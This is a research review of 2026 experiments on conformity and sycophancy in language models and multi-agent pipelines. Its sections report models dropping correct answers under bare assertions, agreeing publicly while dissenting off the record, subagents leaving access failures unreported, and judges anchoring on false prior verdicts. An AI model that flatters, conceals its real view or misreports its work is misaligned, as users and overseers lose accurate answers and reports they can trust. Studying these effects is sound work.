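In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) varied the speaker and kept the claim the same. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, recorded the probability it assigned to each option letter, and took the most probable letter as its answer. They then added that answer to the conversation, inserted a block of text, asked the question again and recorded the new probabilities. Because they used no random sampling, a changed answer had to come from the inserted text or from asking the question again.

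In the main condition, the block had six lines that all asserted the wrong answer the model had ranked most likely. Only the attribution varied. With no speaker, the block began "The following text appeared before your final answer" and then repeated "The answer is B." In other versions, the same line came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, or from a panel introduced as expert professors. In another, named people such as Alice said they were fairly sure of the answer. Two baselines asserted no answer.

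The table gives averages over six models and seven question sets. In the last four rows, the six lines state a wrong answer for the first column and the right answer for the second.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
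| Six assertions from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six assertions from named, hedging people | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Six assertions from an expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The expert panel raised harmful revision by 69.1 points compared with a request to double-check. Of those points, 56.2 (81%) appeared when no source was named. With the six neutral reminders as the baseline instead, the share is 78%. Hu and Qu call the revision that remains without a named source the *speaker-free floor*.

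Answers attributed to numbered people did worse on average than answers with no speaker, but the effect varied by model. The label "Person 1" increased harmful revision in two models and reduced it in four. The extra effect of the expert panel ranged from 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 29.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the source matters a good deal for some models. Most of that effect came from the sentence introducing the panel, and little came from the word "Expert" in front of each line.

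### What the floor consists of

Even when a prompt names no speaker, a model trained to serve users may assume that the user endorses any unattributed line in it. Hu and Qu partly address this objection by presenting the lines as the contents of another document. The rate of harmful revision was 80.4% when the lines came from a retrieved reference, 74.8% from an unknown webpage and 67.7% from a corrupted log. The result for the corrupted log is especially hard to explain as an attempt to please someone.

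Simple copying doesn't fully explain the floor either. In a smaller test with two of the models, bare assertions overturned 97.0% of correct answers, but the same assertions described as an unrelated random string overturned 52.0%. Whether the text was presented as evidence made some difference, though evidently not enough. In another control, the assertion named an option that didn't exist, and harmful revision fell to 15.2%. That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers read only the probabilities of the real options and couldn't have recorded a model copying the nonexistent one.

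Part of the floor is probably plain instability. When the six unattributed lines asserted the *right* answer, 25.7% of initially right answers still became wrong, which persuasion can't explain because the lines agreed with the model's first answer. The instability was worse when two of the models had to answer in their own words without seeing any options. Harmful revision with no speaker was then 75.4%, but a request to double-check alone produced about 49%. The unattributed assertion added 26.5 points, and attributing it to an expert panel added only 2.1 more.

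Hu and Qu's results suggest that one assertion is enough to overturn a correct answer, although they often describe the cause as repetition. In a test with two models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers and six identical lines overturned 74.7%, perhaps because the repetition started to look like tampering. One named speaker overturned 51.3%, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. So an executor that writes its theory into the transcript once may influence the advisor as much as one that keeps repeating it. And if five subagents repeat a suspicion they got from the same orchestrator, their reports may sway a model that reads them without giving it any more evidence.

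The revised answers gave little sign that the models had changed their minds. After a harmful revision, the models gave their new answer an average probability of 0.92, although the asserted option had started at 0.06. Hu and Qu also asked for explanations. When the assertion had no speaker, 95% of the explanations argued from the content of the question and 1.4% mentioned reconsidering. An agent that asked about its own theory would receive a confident technical argument for it.

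### Misleading and correcting

Correct assertions had about as much effect as wrong ones. With no speaker, correct assertions raised beneficial revision by 55.5 points over the request to double-check, and wrong assertions raised harmful revision by 56.2 points. This seems to contradict *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which used the same pool of questions and four of the same models. In that study, six wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six correct peers raised beneficial revision only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

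The baselines probably explain much of the difference. Qu and colleagues compared unanimous peers with a divided group in which three gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was ahead in that group, so the baseline had already corrected many mistakes, leaving fewer for the unanimous peers to correct. The methods also differ in other ways, and questions that a model gets wrong are presumably harder. But the finding that models are "easier to mislead than to correct" looks weaker than the paper's title suggests.

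As in the earlier worked example, a model can lose accuracy even though it changes wrong answers more readily than right ones. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the condition for yes-or-no questions when the other party always disagrees. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the beneficial revision rate and *h* the harmful one, then revision raises accuracy only when

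b / h > a / (1 − a)

A model that starts 90% right must be more than nine times as ready to drop a wrong answer as a right one.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, and supplied the evidence for the answer with each question. All five lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points, when another assistant, described as a specialist, stated the opposite answer without giving reasons. In a smaller test that included four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to pass the threshold.

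### Whether newer models behave the same way

Hu and Qu's models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the models developers would normally choose as advisors. Within the Qwen family the floor rose with size, from 62.1% to 73.3% to 91.8%, so there is no reason to assume that scale alone removes it. But a result of 66.5% on these models is very weak evidence of the rate in a current frontier model.

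Experiments on newer models vary the source without removing it, so they can measure the effect of a label but not how often models reverse their answers when no source is given. Tang and Lin attributed the same argument to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist. The specialist label had a fairly small effect, raising reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three commercial models and by an average of 2.0 points in the four newer ones.

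Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between two words after reading that other participants had all picked the one it used less often. With ten participants, the models moved 49 points toward a word they already used fairly often, 30 points toward an unused word close in meaning to their favourite, and not at all toward a word with a very different meaning. Moving between these words is hardly an error, since several would be acceptable answers. But the pattern is worrying for advice about software faults, where a wrong diagnosis, such as blaming the cache, is usually plausible.

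In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim whether it came from the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. They followed experts and textbooks more than the user, and the user somewhat more than an unnamed third party. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy, the models followed sources with higher accuracy more often.

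These results suggest that much of what researchers call sycophancy is a model treating a bare claim as stronger evidence than it is. The same team found some support for this inside two small open models. When they zeroed out 1,000 weights that contributed to agreement with users, the models agreed less with users' mistakes but also responded less to experts and reference works, including when those sources were right.

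### Labels for model family and expertise

Communication accommodation theory predicts that an advisor will move further toward a request from its own model family. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested a similar prediction with 12 open models and nine sets of questions. Each model read the same wrong answer from seven peers, labeled as belonging to its own group or another one.

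| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Model adopted it |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
| Own model family | 16.4% |
| GPT models | 6.9% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Own colour group, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

Despite the title, the rise for a model's own family was not statistically significant. Ten of the 12 models did show a rise, though, and leaving out one unusual model made the effect significant. The drop for the other family was clearer. Since that family was always GPT, the drop might reflect what models have learned about GPT. But meaningless colour groups produced an even larger drop, so dividing the participants into "us" and "them" may be enough to cause it.

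When the models reasoned step by step, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and model family no longer made a significant difference. An advisor that reasons before it replies may therefore show little of this bias. The 13.3% is far below the 57.4% that Hu and Qu found for numbered people, so these rates depend strongly on the questions and the prompt.

Labelling an answer as a model's own seems to have little effect on whether the model corrects it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models identical answers labelled as their own or as another model's. The "own" label raised ratings by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but in the matched comparison the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because they missed no errors, the test can't show whether the label would affect corrections on harder questions.

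A source's expertise influences models more than whether the source is human. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine friends, nine experts or nine other language models had all given a certain answer. On reading-comprehension questions, the tested models matched wrong experts 36.5% of the time and wrong language models 16.0% of the time. They got 10 to 12% of these questions wrong with no outside opinion, so the other language models had only a small effect. Human friends had about as little influence. The experiment did not include a panel of expert AI systems, the closest match to a specialised agent asking for advice.

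A model's trust ratings are a poor predictor of which source it will follow. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but chose the algorithm more often when they had to rely on one of the two.

### The case for normative conformity

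If most of the effect comes from treating text as evidence, it is what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, argue that models also go along with others to gain acceptance. They tested this with a question that has no right answer. The prompt places a model in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. It assigns the model a private preference for one fruit and states that a few colleagues prefer the other.

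The conditions then differ in one sentence, which says whether the ballot is secret or named. Four of six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to naming the ballot, but it did respond when the vote would count in its performance review or when it would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed.

The speaker-free baseline can't explain these differences. The colleagues and their opinions were the same in both conditions, so the models must have responded to the description of the social situation. This is evidence against treating all conformity as a reaction to text.

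The evidence has other weaknesses. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set five of the six models to produce little or no random variation, so many of the runs were probably near-copies. The prompt had assigned the models the preference they gave up, and a model may simply have been playing a sensible employee who doesn't care much about fruit. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) also points out that simulated colleagues can't reward or punish anyone, and proposes repeating such tests among real agents that can.

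Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran a similar test on questions with right answers. They told the models either that the user would see the reply and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would read the reply and could act on that information. So being observed may sway a model's vote about fruit but not its answer to a factual question. But the models were also told in both conditions that only correctness would count, and the result might change if the user's approval decided the score.

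Advisors get questions of fact, such as whether a comma in a product name breaks the import script, and questions that are partly a matter of judgement, such as whether to rewrite the script now or after the next release. On questions of judgement, an advisor might well give more weight to keeping the asking agent satisfied.

### What counts as accommodation

In the human theory, accommodation is adjustment to somebody, so only the part of a model's movement that depends on the source qualifies. In Hu and Qu's averages, this part is 12.9 points for the expert panel. For numbered people it is minus 9.1 points, which would count as a slight tendency to diverge. The much larger movement that does not depend on the source is a response to text, and calling it accommodation would suggest a relationship that the experiment had removed.

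*Accommodation pressure*, as defined at the start, doesn't require a speaker. Much of it may come from the wording of the request rather than from the asking agent's rank, family or approval. An advisor could pick up the cache theory from a code comment, a file called "cache_fix" or a line in the executor's notes, with no sign that anyone wants it to agree. Telling the advisor that the asking agent is junior, or comes from another company, would leave that text in place.

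## Experiments on the advisor's role, its history with the asker and its private answers

In most of the experiments so far, a model read a single request from a source identified only by a label. A working advisor often has more context, such as an assigned role, notes from earlier conversations, or the knowledge that it will deal with the same agent again. Researchers have varied all of these, usually with human users or models playing human characters. Some have also asked models for a second answer that nobody else in the conversation will see.

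### Advisor and peer

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl tested how personal details about a user affect a model's replies. They had GPT-4o write 500 short descriptions of imaginary people, based on random combinations of age, education, personality and other traits. Nine models then answered the same questions with and without one of these descriptions. Another model compared each pair of replies, so a score of 50% means the description made no difference.

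Kelley and Riedl measured the models' independence from the user's beliefs differently in each task.

| Task | Model's role | What the judge looked for | Personalised reply had more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 requests for personal advice | Advisor | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| 250 disputes in which the user was at fault | Advisor | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| 100 debates, after the user disagreed | Peer | Openness to the user's position | 72.6% |

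Personal details about the user made models more likely to challenge the user's view of a problem when giving advice, but more open to the user's side when debating. In the advice task, the personalised replies were also more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%.

The direction of the effect loosely supports the theory's prediction that an advisor converges less when its role sets it apart from the asker. Kelley and Riedl inferred the role from the dataset and never gave a model the same question in both roles, so the topic and the measure changed along with the role. They also measured how much personal details changed a model's answers, not how independent the answers were, so an advisor could become more critical than before and still accept more false premises than a peer. An advisor that learns something relevant about the user may simply have better grounds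 for reframing the question, which would be helpful adaptation.

The roles are even harder to separate in the longer conversations. One model, Qwen3 235B, played both sides of ten-round arguments, defending either a debating position or a person's long-term goal against their immediate wishes. Kelley and Riedl class both as peer conversations, although the second looks a lot like advice. In both, the model gave way more often as the rounds went on. A description of the user made no significant difference here, but rebuttals that drew on the user's supposed experience did. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since personal experience is a kind of evidence.

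### Conversation history and memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real chat histories. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, and the students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to other models and measured two kinds of sycophancy separately.

The first was agreement. Five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the poster had done anything wrong. The last two columns show the change in percentage points when the model also had the student's past conversations, or a short memory profile that a model had written from them.

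| Model | No history | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

In three models, the summary had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason. It reports sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory systems than with the conversation left in the context, and concludes that these systems tend to store a user's misconceptions and drop the context that corrected them. An advisor's notes could likewise record that the agent had traced the crashes to the cache, but leave out the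 crash that happened when the cache was empty.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

The second kind was mirroring the student's political perspective. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained government policies, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views on a four-point scale. A history with the student made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views. Ratings rose by a quarter to half a point for students whose politics the model described very accurately. So a long context alone can increase agreement, but mirroring requires some knowledge of what the person thinks. An advisor that receives an executor's full transcript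 has both a long context and information about what the executor thinks.

Memory can also carry an error past the end of a conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls this *persistent sycophancy* and introduces 1,600 tasks for measuring it. An agent accepts a user's claim, writes it in its notes, and relies on the note in a later chat where it can't see the original conversation. Starting an advisor with a fresh context therefore gives little protection if it then reads its old notes.

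### Repeated questioning

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 4 to 11% of their answers. When the user asserted the opposite answer, the models changed 15.5 to 34%, mostly from right to wrong.

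The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. Jittham reports that the share of reviews the models called genuine rose by an average of 12.8 points under this pressure, but the results for the six models average about 11.2. Accuracy reportedly fell by 6.3 points, but it should have fallen by about 13 if 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right. The study is reasonable evidence only that a bare contradiction could overturn correct answers in these models.

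Whether a model can see its own earlier answer may matter more than how often someone challenges it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had four open-weight models complete factual statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The models then read the same wrong answer from three other agents and completed each statement again. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer, and on 89% when the researchers replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Two other models also gave in more often with their answer hidden, but Llama 3.1 8B gave in less. Deutsch and Gerard similarly found that people who wrote down an answer first were harder to sway. Presumably a visible answer would also make a wrong diagnosis harder to correct.

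### From human users to AI agents

Except for Ni and Zou's, the results on personal details, memory and repeated challenges come from real or simulated human users. They may not hold when the asker is an AI agent, which has no age or self-image and whose history is mostly code and tool results.

Some direct evidence suggests that models treat humans and other AIs differently. In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj showed four models one answer from a human and the opposite answer from another language model. The models changed their original answers to reading-comprehension questions in only 4 to 7% of cases. When they did, they moved toward a human expert 91% of the time, but toward a human friend only 40%. So results with human experts probably overstate how far an advisor would follow another AI, while results with ordinary users could err in either direction.

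### Conforming in public

According to communication accommodation theory, people can converge in what they say without converging in what they think. Several experiments test for something similar in models by comparing a public answer with a private one.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a requirement to return to the office. YS told 16 of them in the prompt that they privately opposed the policy and the other four that they supported it, then asked each agent what it truly thought before the discussion began. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% (GPT-4o-mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents conformed in public.

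These rates are less dramatic than they sound, because a neutral statement counted as conforming and the prompt told opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in". When YS removed that goal, along with a statement that others seemed to support the policy, the rates were still 52 to 92%. But the prompt also assigned the private opposition, so an agent that voiced it in private was mostly repeating its instructions. An advisor might defend a diagnosis it had worked out from a log either more or less firmly than an opinion it had been assigned.

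The public silence misled the other agents. When asked in private after the discussion, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49% of the group opposed the policy, but the true figure was 80%. An orchestrator reading several polite reports could underestimate its subagents' doubts in the same way.

### The strength of authority

YS also varied the authority behind each policy, from a few people mentioning it casually to a mandate from the top. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88%, and was highest when the authority was weakest. This counts against the theory's prediction that advisors converge more toward those who rank above them. A test that pooled all the runs found a difference between levels (p = 0.005), but conformity didn't rise steadily with authority, and six of the eight models showed no significant difference when tested individually.

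However, the design made an effect of authority hard to detect. Each level of authority had its own scenarios, so the topic changed along with the authority. The instructions for writing the scenarios required dissent to have negative social consequences at every level, even the weakest. Conformity was also already above 80%, so it had little room to rise.

Other experiments do find that status matters. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, then introduced one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". After seeing each other's ratings, the junior moved toward the senior in 59% of trials and the senior toward the junior in 24%. The effect disappeared when Barkett gave the senior title to a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the junior title to GPT-4.1-nano. Both then deferred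 about 75% of the time. This is one of the few tests of rank between AI agents, but the models are small and old, and the titles combine rank with expertise.

Expertise alone has an effect in some studies. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models were generally more likely to yield as the user's claimed expertise rose, although in GPT-5.4 this depended on how uncertain the model was. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4%, and argues that descriptions of skill carry less weight than recognised positions, such as board-certified physician. This difference can't explain YS's result, because chief executives and boards are recognised positions too.

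A more likely explanation is that an expert's opinion is evidence about questions with right answers. A physician's opinion makes a diagnosis more probable, but a chief executive's order to work in the office isn't evidence that doing so is a good idea. If this explanation is right, an advisor should respond more to signs that the asking agent is well informed than to signs that it is in charge. None of these experiments gave the higher-ranking party a manager's power to order revisions, though, and that power could well make rank matter more.

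### Off-the-record answers

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, gave models a reason to avoid disagreeing without telling them to agree. Two copies of a model, in roles that favoured opposite sides, discussed a decision such as whether to submit a manuscript now or later. At each turn, a copy gave its partner a public answer and also gave an off-the-record answer that the partner would never see. In some runs, the prompt added that one participant owed the other for past help or would depend on them in future.

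Across ten models, that participant's public and off-the-record decisions differed 2.8% of the time without the added relationship and 39.9% of the time with it. When the added context gave the participant more reason to keep to its own side, the decisions differed 0.5% of the time, so extra context alone doesn't explain the gap. In one off-the-record response, a model wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for a promotion was insufficient.

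The table shows how often the dependent participant took its partner's side when it expected to need the partner later. Without the added relationship, these models did so at most 12% of the time, publicly or privately.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record | The two answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
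| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to have converged only outwardly. A developer who asked for its confidential opinion would usually have got its original view. Asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in confidence would not have recovered its original view, because its private answers moved as far as its public ones. A check that measured only the gap between public and private answers would therefore have wrongly rated Flash-Lite the most independent model in the table.

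The experiment supports the theory's prediction about approval, since the models converged more when they had something to gain from their partner. But the models were playing people with careers and sponsors, and the decisions had no right answer. An advisor may face no equivalent pressure when it has no career to protect and is answering a question about an import script.

### Why a private answer is only another output

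A model produces its private answer the same way as its public one, by continuing the text it is given. If the prompt describes a junior academic speaking in confidence, a candid complaint about a powerful colleague is a natural continuation. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues accept this, and treat the off-the-record answers as a second output for comparison, not as a readout of belief. This is even clearer in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), where the prompt suggests that the private and public answers might differ by asking for a line marked private and a line marked public in a single reply.

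It helps to collect one answer before the model has seen anyone else's view. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) has agents decide privately before they read their peers' public comments. That first decision is a blind answer, whereas a private answer given after the comments is still a response to them.

Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activations to avoid relying on a second answer. To name the capital in the Sagrada Familia question, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The researchers used a method that estimates which words a model is close to producing, and checked how often the unstated link, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words or word parts in the model's vocabulary. They then subtracted the rate for an unrelated link. When the model had given in to the wrong answer, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 and 0.24 for two other models,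 and only 0.03 for Llama. With the model's earlier answer hidden, the difference was at least 0.25 for all four.

A model can state the majority's answer while still working out the fact that leads to the right one. Artificially strengthening the original link restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases in the two Qwen models, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated link, but did not restore it in the other two models.

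Internal readings don't show what a model believes, as Ni and Zou acknowledge, because a model can represent a fact without endorsing it. The readings also weren't a better source of advice than the stated answers. When copies of a model debated freely, the most common answer in their readings after the first round of discussion was slightly less accurate than the most common stated answer. A low reading is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered the agents to give a wrong answer, the readings fell to almost zero in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

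## Studies of delegation, revision and review in pipelines

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a wrong view and presented it to a model. In a working pipeline, the view comes from the orchestrator, whose beliefs enter when it writes a request and can enter again when it sends work back for revision or decides which reports to trust. Studies of pipelines are therefore closer to what developers will encounter in practice, but they also mix accommodation with other problems that arise when one agent hands work to another.

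### Requests that change the question

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models from 2025 questions that each asked for several facts. The facts were the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each model worked in four set-ups. In one it answered from memory, and in another it searched the web itself. In the other two it acted as an orchestrator that could not search but could ask subagents to look up facts on the web. The orchestrator had to delegate every fact in one of these two set-ups and could answer from memory in the other. The subagents ran on the same model as the orchestrator, and they exchanged only requests and final answers with it.

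The table gives the share of facts each set-up got right, averaged over the models and datasets.

| Set-up | Facts older than the models' training | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did not reduce performance on older facts on average, so handing work over is not harmful in itself. Performance fell on newer facts, where the orchestrator could not have learned the answer and often misinterpreted the subject of its own question.

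Orchestrators often added details to the user's question before passing it on. When GPT-5 had to delegate a question about an older book, it usually told the subagent what kind of work the title was, and these additions were right 93% of the time. For books published after its training, they were right 6% of the time. When a user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked the subagent for the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent gave the song's correct year, 2015. When a user asked about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked for the year of the "most notable film or short film" of that name. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

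Single agents made similar assumptions in their own searches. GPT-5's additions about the kind of work were right 63% of the time in those searches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were always wrong for the new books. But a single agent still has the user's question in its context when the results come back, so it can notice that it searched for the wrong thing, while a subagent has only the altered question. Forbidding additions would also block some that help. One orchestrator named the author of a book called *Sebring*, which led the subagent to the right book.

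### Three failures behind one score

The subagent that gave the year of the song correctly answered a mistaken request. It had no way of knowing that the user wanted a novel, so calling its answer accommodation would blame it unfairly.

The film request is closer to adopting a wrong view. The subagent had found evidence that the title belonged to a novel, and a good advisor would have mentioned it, much as the best reply to the cache question rejected the premise. But the request specified a film, so the subagent may have ignored the novel as irrelevant. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask the same subagent about "the work titled *The Calamity Club*". If it then answered 2026, the word "film" caused the error. Still, a better test of independence would be whether the subagent answers the original request with "no such film, but there is a 2026 novel".

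The third failure is that information gets lost between agents, which can happen even when no agent changes its position. When a web page blocked access, single agents still got about 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

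Orchestrators also sometimes rejected correct reports. In one case, a subagent running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the publication year at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged only 0.2 to 0.3% of correct reports. They delegated the same question again far more often, after 6.4% of correct reports on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. Repeating the question wastes calls but doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

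The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each problem could matter. Forced delegation lowered scores on newer facts by an average of 9 points across 16 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5's score on economic growth fell from 0.89 to 0.35, accounting for more than 3 of those points. Unreported access failures were common in that combination. When Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report blocked pages, GPT-5's score rose from 0.35 to 0.44, but gpt-oss-120b's fell by the same amount. The books, where the false additions are best documented, account for a little over 4 points. Even if false assumptions caused every additional error about books, they would explain less than half of the average loss, and part of that would be plain obedience.

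### Work that a manager can send back

An orchestrator can also press its view after another agent has finished its work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five agents write market reports on gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. In each team, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic worked in sequence under a manager. For each of 43 products, two teams with the same models in the same roles each wrote a report. The manager of the hierarchical team could reject work and require the agent to revise it, at most twice per report, while the manager of the flat team could only comment.

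Five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports scored higher on utility (4.72 against 4.62, d = 0.42) and on clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps were consistent but small, at about a tenth of a point. The clarity result lost statistical significance when the researchers removed any one of three of the five judges. Of two people who compared 20 of the pairs, one preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19.

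The hierarchical teams' reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than the flat teams' reports. The rate was 5.0 per thousand words instead of 3.3, or fewer than two extra hedges in a typical report. The extra hedges were added in revision. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' finished reports in hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. Second drafts had about two more hedges per thousand words than first drafts, though a typical second draft kept 88% of the earlier text. In the 11 runs in which the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than the flat teams'.

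Agachan and colleagues interpret this as compliance, in which the writer keeps its analysis but commits to it less. Whether it is accommodation depends on what the manager objected to. Suppose a draft says that the laptop overheats, and the writer changes this to "may overheat" after the manager asks it to reconsider. If only two of 30 customers complained of heat, the new wording is more accurate and the change is helpful adaptation. If 25 complained, the writer has weakened a sound claim because the manager questioned it. Counting hedging words can't distinguish the two changes. Even the second is an unusual kind of view convergence, since a manager that calls a section weak may not have a different conclusion for the writer to move toward.

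The experiment also can't separate the effect of the manager's authority from the effect of revision, because the flat teams never revised their work. A peer's request for another draft might have produced just as many hedges, since even a request to double-check made Hu and Qu's models abandon some right answers. The managers with authority also read all the team's work after every step, while the managers in the flat teams read only the latest piece.

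Revision can help when the complaint is true. When agents failed a hidden check, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) told them only that verification had failed. In one round of repairs they fixed a third to a half of their failures, but the rate at which they broke things rose by 3 to 9 points. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) instead told agents that correct work was faulty, whether it was their own or inherited from an earlier stage. According to the paper's subtitle, agents damage correct work when falsely accused. An orchestrator that can run a test before demanding a revision is therefore in a much better position than one that can only give an opinion.

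### Reviews that come with an earlier verdict

A reviewer may receive an earlier verdict along with the work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, a note described the text as a revision and gave a false previous score, chosen at random below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Code review was the least affected of the four task types, with an average drop of 0.05 points.

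The models may not have been moving toward the earlier score. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 reacted about as strongly to a previous score of 3.9 as to one of 1.0. It may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, whatever the score.

The same team also used GPT-4.1 to check whether marketing messages complied with the rules, with human labels as the reference. An older model had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. Wrong earlier labels also introduced new errors. When GPT-4.1 was shown one for other messages that it had labelled correctly by itself, it switched to the wrong label in 10.2% of cases.

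Hints much vaguer than a score can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked three models to choose the better of two pieces of code. A short note favoured one piece, for example by calling it a refined version or stating that 90% of developers preferred its style. Several such notes made the judges more accurate when the notes favoured the right code and less accurate when they favoured the wrong code. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two summaries written by the same language model but labelled one as the work of traditional machine learning. When the judges had no step-by-step instructions, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of their probability toward the summary the labels favoured.

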